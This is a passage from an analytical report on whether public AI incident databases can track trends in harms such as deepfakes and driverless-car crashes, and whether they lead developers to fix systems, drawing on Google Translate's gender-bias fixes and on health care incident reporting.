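4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** incidents settle at a high level relative to use.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects.
6. **Rare and mitigated:** controls work, and incidents are infrequent and mild.

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. Each phase may need a different response, from watching for early signs in the first two to audits and compulsory reports when a harm is spreading.

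To choose a phase, the researchers first correct the monthly counts for reporting delays. Where they have the data, they then adjust for exposure and for media attention, which they measure with Google searches. Next they look for lasting changes. For deepfakes they use PELT, an algorithm that finds the dates when the average level shifted and penalizes each extra date to avoid reacting to small fluctuations. For driverless cars they also use a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each month belongs to one of several unobserved states and estimates which is most likely. They then use simple rules to assign a phase based on the level and recent trend.

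### Nowcasting

Correcting for delays is a form of nowcasting, which means estimating the present from data that are still coming in. Suppose editors have recorded eight incidents for last month, and in the past they had found 40% of a month's incidents by this point. The estimate is then 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. Without the correction, the most recent months would nearly always look safer than they were.

Abraham and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had picked up 97.7% of its deepfake incidents since 2021 within four months. They therefore corrected only the last four months of counts, and never multiplied a count by more than five. For driverless cars they corrected the last six months, because reports arrived much more slowly, with an average delay of 170 days.

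Nowcasting works only if delays stay similar. If editors in the example had become faster and already found 80% of last month's incidents, the true number would be ten and the nowcast would be twice that. The measured delays may also be too short, because a 2025 incident discovered in 2027 isn't in the data yet. Nowcasting corrects for late reports, but not for incidents that nobody ever reports. McGregor, one of the researchers, told the NIST workshop that nowcasting was possible "but also super hard".

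### A test against official crash reports

Driverless cars are one of the few areas where the method can be checked, because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each month from 2019 to early 2025 twice, once using the AI Incident Database and once using the state's collision reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, barely better than the 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062).

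The two sources diverged after Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, following an incident in which one of them dragged a pedestrian. The state's records show six to eight Cruise collisions a month before the suspension and almost none afterward. Driverless car incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, however. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise to a surge in press coverage.

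Dividing by exposure did not correct for the missing records. The database had 39 incidents for a period in which the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. That looks similar to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers in general, but Abraham and colleagues, who make the comparison, warn against relying on it. The federal crash reports that Mengesha and colleagues used gave 9.4 per million miles for 2024. The figures cover different places and kinds of event, but crashes that no newspaper reported probably account for much of the gap. Dividing recorded incidents by exposure gives the true rate, r, multiplied by the share of incidents that were recorded, p, which is small here.

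Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the phase, with the statistics as one input. They tried this by reading the database's records, and identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the main changes in risk. These dates are sensible, but the exercise is weak evidence that expert judgment can replace official data, because the researchers had presumably already seen the state's figures. They also assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe, which is one of the things monitoring is supposed to check.

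### Deepfakes

No official record exists for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues could not check the result of their second case study in the same way. They used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate exposure, they counted the "stars" users had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and halved the weight of each star every two years.

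They found a lasting increase in recorded deepfake incidents starting in March 2022. The database averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before then and 6.5 a month afterwards. They describe the 43 months after the increase as "endemic and unmitigated".

The researchers still found a move to a higher level when they varied their settings, though its date changed. The label is less certain because they overrode the one their six-phase rules gave, "endemic and mitigated", as they knew of no measure that had permanently lowered the risk. When they split the data into shorter periods, the last period, February to September 2025, had the most incidents, at 13.2 a month. The rules still produced the label "rare and mitigated" for that period because the tools had also become more popular.

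The explanation for the shift is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the release of tools such as Roop, but their appendix dates Roop's viral spread to 2023, a year too late to explain it. GitHub stars measure programmers' interest and leave out commercial services, so the adjusted figures don't show how often a deepfake does harm.

Abraham and colleagues also report that deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after later international agreements. They compared the three months before each event with the three months after. At the 2020 rate, those six months would contain only one or two incidents, far too few to judge a policy.

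The paper reports several other limits. No adjustment can fully separate a rise in deepfakes from a rise in the number of people looking for them. An academic demonstration counts as much as a fraud that costs millions, and other analysts might draw the phases differently. The paper's three forecasts for the following year ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month, so the data cannot show whether the number will rise or fall.

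### What public data can support

The two studies suggest different answers for different harms:

| Question | Answer from public data | What a better answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do driverless cars in the US crash less often per mile? | Probably yes, from 2024 to 2025 | Monthly mileage from every company |
| Do chatbots respond better to users at risk of self-harm? | Tentatively yes, mostly on OpenAI's figures | Regular figures from every large provider, measured in the same way and split by age |
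| Does face recognition lead to more wrongful arrests per search? | Unknown, beyond a minimum number of cases | Counts of searches and resulting arrests from the police, split by race |
| Do deepfake scams succeed more often? | Unknown | Surveys of the public, and figures from the platforms where scams appear |
| Did a new kind of harm start spreading last month? | A rough warning at best | Prompt compulsory reports that analysts can see |

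Exposure figures from developers would help most with chatbots, because the companies already know how many people use them. They would help less with deepfakes, because anyone can download an open-source tool and use it without the developer's knowledge. The police have the missing figures for face recognition, but a total would not be enough to assess fairness, as with TriageAid, the invented hospital tool.

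Faster compulsory reporting would mainly improve the data on recent months. Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity, and want Article 73 of the EU's AI Act to cover all types of incident. These changes would make nowcasting easier, but only if analysts can see the reports. California, for example, keeps the reports it receives confidential.

New reporting laws will make trends harder to study. When a duty to report takes effect, the share of incidents that get recorded may jump, which would raise the count even if the systems are no more dangerous than before. The OECD's plan to add public submissions and court rulings to its monitor could have the same effect. To account for this, analysts can keep the old and new sources separate and start a new trend line on the day the rules change.

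## Whether incident records change how systems are built

Even if researchers could show that a harm had become rarer, they would not know whether incident records had helped. Paeth and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database's goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur. For that to happen, somebody who builds AI has to:

1. find a past incident that is relevant to their system
2. recognise that their system could fail in the same way
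3. write a test for the failure
4. change the system if it fails the test
5. run the test again to check the result

An incident record can fail to change a system at any step between the report and the product. If a developer reads about an incident and worries about it but never writes a test, users get the same product as before.

### Gender bias in Google Translate

Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it". Google Translate used to fill in the missing gender by stereotype. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) reports that the software made the Turkish sentence for "he/she is a doctor" masculine and the equivalent sentence about a nurse feminine.

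The AI Incident Database's *Incident 59* covers this problem with ten source reports from 2016 to 2020. Its one-sentence description credits the discovery to Cornell University, although one attached article names researchers at Princeton. The labels include "unintentional" and "no tangible harm", and the record lists no technical cause.

*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) is probably the most useful attachment for a developer, because it contains a fairness test that others can copy. The researchers took job titles from official American statistics, put each one into a sentence like "he/she is an engineer" in 12 gender-neutral languages, including Hungarian and Yoruba, and had Google Translate turn the sentences into English. A team could run the same test on its own software and count how often the English version states a gender that the original leaves open.

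Google's first fix, in December 2018, made Google Translate show both a feminine and a masculine translation when a Turkish phrase didn't specify gender. But the two translations often differed in more than gender, and the software then didn't offer both. Johnson (2020) reports in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that as Google extended this method to more languages, the method missed up to 40% of the queries that should have had two translations.

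In April 2020 Google changed its translation software to make one translation, check whether it had added a gender, rewrite the sentence with the other gender, and confirm that nothing else had changed. To train the rewriter, engineers swapped the pronouns in a large collection of English text. They used a language model to choose between possible swaps, since "her" can become either "him" or "his".

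Google also measured the result. It counted a translation as biased if it stated a gender that the original did not, and compared the new software with the old:

bias reduction = (old share of biased translations − new share) ÷ old share

The 2018 method reduced biased translations from Turkish by 60%, and the 2020 method reduced them by 95%. If the original software had added a gender to 90 of 100 Turkish sentences, the first method would have left 36 biased translations and the second only four or five. For Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, the 2020 method reduced biased translations by at least 90%.

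An outside test from 2020 found a different problem. In *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, Kayser-Bril translated the feminine and masculine forms of 11 occupations between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French. Of the 440 translations, 182 (41%) were wrong, mostly because feminine forms were translated as masculine ones. For example, the German word for a female president was translated into the masculine form in Italian.

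Google's 95% and Kayser-Bril's 41% can both be right because Google measured how often the software added a gender, while Kayser-Bril mostly found cases where it lost one. Google explained that the software translated through English when it had too few examples of translations between two languages. Most English nouns have no gender, so the gender was lost in the English version. Kayser-Bril tested occupations on their own, and the software sometimes did better when nearby words showed the gender.

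A good fairness test therefore needs some sentences that leave the gender open and others that state it. It should also include longer passages, because the clue to the gender may be in an earlier sentence. *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation* (Stella, 2021) describes test material that Google later released for such passages.

A team building another translator could learn about the problem and find two tests in Incident 59, which is more than many records offer. But the only coverage of Google's fixes in the ten source reports is a news article about the first one, so the team would have to look elsewhere for the rewriting method and how Google measured it.

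The record also can't show whether the cause is the same in another product. Software that translates directly from German to French can't lose the gender by going through English, but it may have learned the same stereotypes from its training text. The record doesn't show how many biased translations real users see, or how few would be acceptable.

The record of Incident 59 did not cause Google's fixes either, because the database opened to the public in November 2020, after both fixes. Researchers and journalists had publicised the bias for years and may well have influenced the company. Johnson's 2020 post mentions only Google's own AI principles as a reason for the work.

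### Finding a relevant incident

A team building a translator would probably think to search incident records for Google Translate, but a team building a tool that summarises patients' notes might not, even though their tool could also turn "she" into "he".

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) recommends finding relevant incidents by comparing what the systems are for. It explains that searching by company or product works badly because results for a widely used model come from many unrelated settings, while the most relevant incident may involve a different model.

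Trustible, an AI governance company that sponsors the AI Incident Database, has built software that matches past incidents to the systems a company plans to use. A language model writes a short statement of the purpose of each system involved in an incident, as somebody might have written it before release. It does the same for the company's planned systems, and the software looks for statements with similar meanings. For example, if a coding assistant once suggested unlicensed code, the software can show that incident to a team building a coding assistant on another model.

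This seems better than guessing search terms, and it doesn't require a company to disclose how its system is built. But Kornilova and colleagues don't report how often the matches were relevant or whether anybody changed a system because of one. They also warn that the generated statements may be wrong, and that a system with no matches may still be risky.

The AI Incident Database's own tool for this purpose, Risk Checklists, may no longer be available. Older copies of the website list it in the menu, but it was no longer listed there in August 2026. There seem to be no public figures on how many people used it.

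Other tools bring incidents to developers who aren't looking for them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) mentions Farsight, which shows people news articles about related incidents while they build a prototype, and RiskRAG, which uses the AI Incident Database and other developers' documents to suggest a model's risks.

Some organisations use incident records. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) lists central banks, corporations, educators and researchers among those who rely on the AI Incident Database. However, the post is about funding, and its list of users doesn't show what they changed.

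### Recognising the same risk

Companies often repeat failures that are already public. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, give several examples. Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. Four years after Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted offensive messages, a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab used offensive language towards LGBTQ and disabled people.

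Feffer and colleagues believe a major reason is that developers don't know about earlier incidents. That is probably true of obscure cases, but the gorilla case was famous. At least some of Meta's engineers must have heard of it, so knowing about a failure evidently doesn't ensure that anybody checks for it.

Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers expect with the harms in incident records. In July 2024, they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, where developers use these documents to describe their models. Of these cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, but in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled in the template. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risks.

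A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from these cards and sorted them into categories. It then sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database in the same way.

| Category | Share of risks that developers listed | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Safety failures and technical limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
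| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation, which made up 15% of the incidents. One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", but that warning wouldn't help anyone prevent a scam.

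The gap is too large to be explained by sorting errors, even though the language model's labels matched human labels for only 84% of a sample of 50 risks. The developers' share of the blame is less clear. Journalists like stories about deepfake scams, so the database may overrepresent them. The developer of a general-purpose model also has less reason to think about a particular fraud than a company that uses the model to build a video service.

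Discrimination is the most common risk on the developers' list, at 44%, but that is a share of the risks mentioned on a small minority of cards, and many of the entries are vague. A card that warned of "possible bias" would not lead anyone to test Turkish sentences about doctors. Rao and colleagues recommend that developers describe the situation in which a harm might occur, which would make tests much easier to write.

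Reading incident records may help people recognise risks. Feffer and colleagues tried this in an 80-minute class with students on a graduate course about AI and ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student looked through ten incidents and chose one to describe. Groups of four then found an incident missing from the database and submitted it. The students answered questions before the class and again within three days after it. Thirty-six answered at least one set, and 30 answered both.

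Two thirds of the students said the database made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it made them less motivated. Some wrote that they better understood how serious AI harms could be. Afterward, more of them considered safety or accountability the most urgent value, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

The researchers suspect this happened because the database contains many vehicle accidents and few cases in which anyone faced serious consequences. They mostly welcome the change, partly because surveys suggest that the American public ranks safety above fairness, while AI practitioners do the opposite. But the change could also be worrying, because discrimination is harder to record as an incident than a car crash, and people who learn about AI harm from a database may come to think that discrimination matters less.

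The study is too small to settle this. It had no control group, so a lecture about any set of AI failures might have had the same effect. Two of the researchers helped teach the course, so students may have given answers they thought their teachers wanted. The study measured attitudes a few days later, but not whether the students went on to build safer or fairer systems.

### What companies did after incidents

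In December 2022 the AI Incident Database opened a form for companies to respond to incidents involving them. Schwartz (2022) promised in *Introducing AI Incident Responses* that the website would praise companies that took part. A good response could describe the cause and the fix, which would save an engineer elsewhere much of the work of finding them.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka examined how this had gone, using a March 2025 copy of the database with 962 incidents and 4,743 source reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports, spread over 48 incidents, as responses. The researchers read these and concluded that only five were official statements of the kind requested. No company appeared to have submitted one directly.

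The other 158 mostly contained reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or companies' comments to journalists and regulators. Some of these comments shifted the blame. For example, after a sepsis detection tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it themselves.

Even the official statements were of little use to engineers, because the companies promised to improve without explaining what they had learned or would do differently. These statements included Microsoft's apology for Tay, a security company's report on a robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini chatbot.

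The response form has therefore failed so far, and praise on a website probably could never have outweighed lawyers' fear of product liability claims. But the count of responses doesn't measure how often companies fix problems. For example, Google changed Translate twice, but its statements aren't among the source reports for Incident 59. Editors also began tagging responses only in 2023, so they may have missed older ones.

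The cases with more substantial responses suggest that outside pressure matters. Detroit's police changed their rules on face recognition after three wrongful arrests and a successful lawsuit. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month when its AI harmed another organisation, but it responded to Tay's users with only a blog post. These few cases involve very different harms, so they are weak evidence of a general pattern. They do show why a database entry shouldn't be credited with every change that follows an incident.

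### Why developers neglect documentation

To see whether an incident applies to them, developers also need to know how their own system works. A translation company can check much faster whether it has Google's problem with lost genders if it has recorded which languages it translates through English.

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) examines 37 proposals for documenting AI systems and 22 studies of how such documents work in practice. It finds that organisations often don't give staff enough time or reward for writing the documents. Poor communication between teams can keep information from the people who need it, and employees who notice an ethical problem may not be able to act on it. Documentation also tends to fit badly with daily work, so it becomes an extra task.

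Winecoff and Bogen selected the publications by judgement rather than fixed rules, and the studies weren't specifically about incident reports. Incentives are probably a bigger problem for incident reports, though. An engineer who writes a careful account of a failure spends a day on it, mostly helps people at other companies, and may create evidence for a lawsuit.

Staff also have to write much of this down during development because, as Winecoff and Bogen point out, nobody can tell from a finished system which reviews it went through or how people labelled its data.

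Automatic tests avoid some of these problems. If an engineer adds the Turkish sentences to the checks that run before every release, the test keeps running even if the engineer leaves or everyone forgets Incident 59. Somebody still has to write the test and decide what score is good enough.

### Collecting too much and doing too little

Hospitals have much more experience with incident reports than AI companies do, and their results are not encouraging. Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that health care copied aviation's reporting forms but not the investigations that made them useful, and that as a result "we collect too much and do too little".

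Health care modelled its incident reporting on aviation, where one report of a faulty orange wire in an aircraft should let the whole industry check the same type of aircraft and repair it quickly. Macrae thinks that health care ended up storing reports instead, much as British Airways had done. In 1989 the airline had 47 filing cabinets full of old investigations, and searching them all for trends would have taken a very large staff.

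Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in one National Health Service reporting system. Another report of an ordinary fall adds little, and repeated reports of the same accident may mean that staff report incidents well but the organisation learns little from them. Macrae wants hospitals to focus on serious or surprising events, have an independent team investigate them, and hold managers responsible for making improvements.

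Health workers have made similar complaints more recently. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* describes a survey in which 52 people who had filed reports criticised what happened next. The most common complaint, made in 19 of their 65 remarks, was that reporting rarely led to concrete change. Another 12 remarks were about getting no feedback. These figures cover only people who had a complaint, so they don't show how common the problem is among all staff.

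Macrae's criticism only partly fits AI. The AI Incident Database is tiny compared with a health service's collection, so it hardly has too many records. But the criticism that people "do too little" with the records seems fair. Researchers have put a lot of work into forms, categories and labelling software, but nobody has the job of asking other translation companies whether they have fixed the problem in Incident 59.

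Macrae also argues that the first report needs little detail because investigators will find out the rest. This is a good argument against ever longer forms, but it assumes that an investigation will follow. Most AI incidents are not investigated, so the first reports may be the only information anyone gets.

*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a published reply to Macrae, defends large reporting systems. It comes from a group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practices and similar services in England and Wales. The group agrees that simply collecting more reports is not the answer, but sees an opportunity in targeted reporting.

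Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *Patient safety's missing link*, accept that health care has concentrated on reporting incidents instead of responding to them. They still think large collections of reports are uniquely placed to raise awareness of risks, and they want people with clinical expertise to help identify and reduce those risks.

Hospitals can also build follow-up into their software. Patient Safety Learning's *I'm going to datix you* describes software at The Ottawa Hospital that creates an incident record automatically, for example when a patient returns to the emergency department within three days. The software then prompts a clinician to review the record and decide whether somebody should investigate. An AI company could similarly send each new incident that matches one of its products to a named engineer, who would have to run a test or explain why none was needed.

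Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises an article arguing that many of the problems would ease if reporting systems focused on how each health care provider learns from its own incidents. This local approach would help with a problem in one hospital's routines, but it would help less with a fault in a translation model that thousands of companies use, since each company might see only a few errors.

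These replies show that a reporting system can do more than store reports if somebody funds analysis and follow-up. NASA's aviation system, for instance, has analysts and sends out alerts. But alerts and lessons do not guarantee fewer accidents. Sehgal notes that investment in health care reporting has been associated with success, but its overall impact has been mixed. GovAI's proposal to require plans for fixing AI failures, and to check that companies carry them out, would at least make somebody responsible for the step that Macrae finds missing.

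### Has a public record led to a fix?

There seems to be no well-documented case of an entry in a public AI incident database leading a developer to make a specific fix. Google's work on Translate is a good example of testing and repair, but it came before the database opened. Detroit's police made changes after losing a lawsuit. The repairs OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face incident came from its own investigation, and there are no published results showing whether Trustible's matching method has led to changes in any system.

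The lack of examples is evidence that fixes prompted by these records are not common, because the database has existed for eight years and its supporters have good reason to publicise a success. But it doesn't prove that the records have never helped. If an engineer reads about an incident and prevents a similar one, there is no failure for a journalist to report, and the company may not want to reveal that its product had the same weakness.

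There is better evidence for the more limited claim that people can learn a lot from public documents when official investigators have contributed to them. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae's later study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including technical, organisational and cultural ones. Regulators had published detailed reports on that crash, but most incidents in the database have no such reports.

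The most convincing evidence that a system has become fairer comes from measuring the same gap before and after a change. Google did this for gendered translations, and developers and outside experts did it for the health care system that had put White patients ahead of Black patients. People can use an incident record to help decide what to measure, but they need to repeat the test to show that the gap has shrunk.

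Companies could make the influence of incident records much easier to study by labelling each test with the number of the incident that prompted it, as programmers often do with bugs. If a translation company labelled its Turkish test sentences "Incident 59", an auditor could see when the test was added, whether the software had failed it, and what the engineers changed afterwards.
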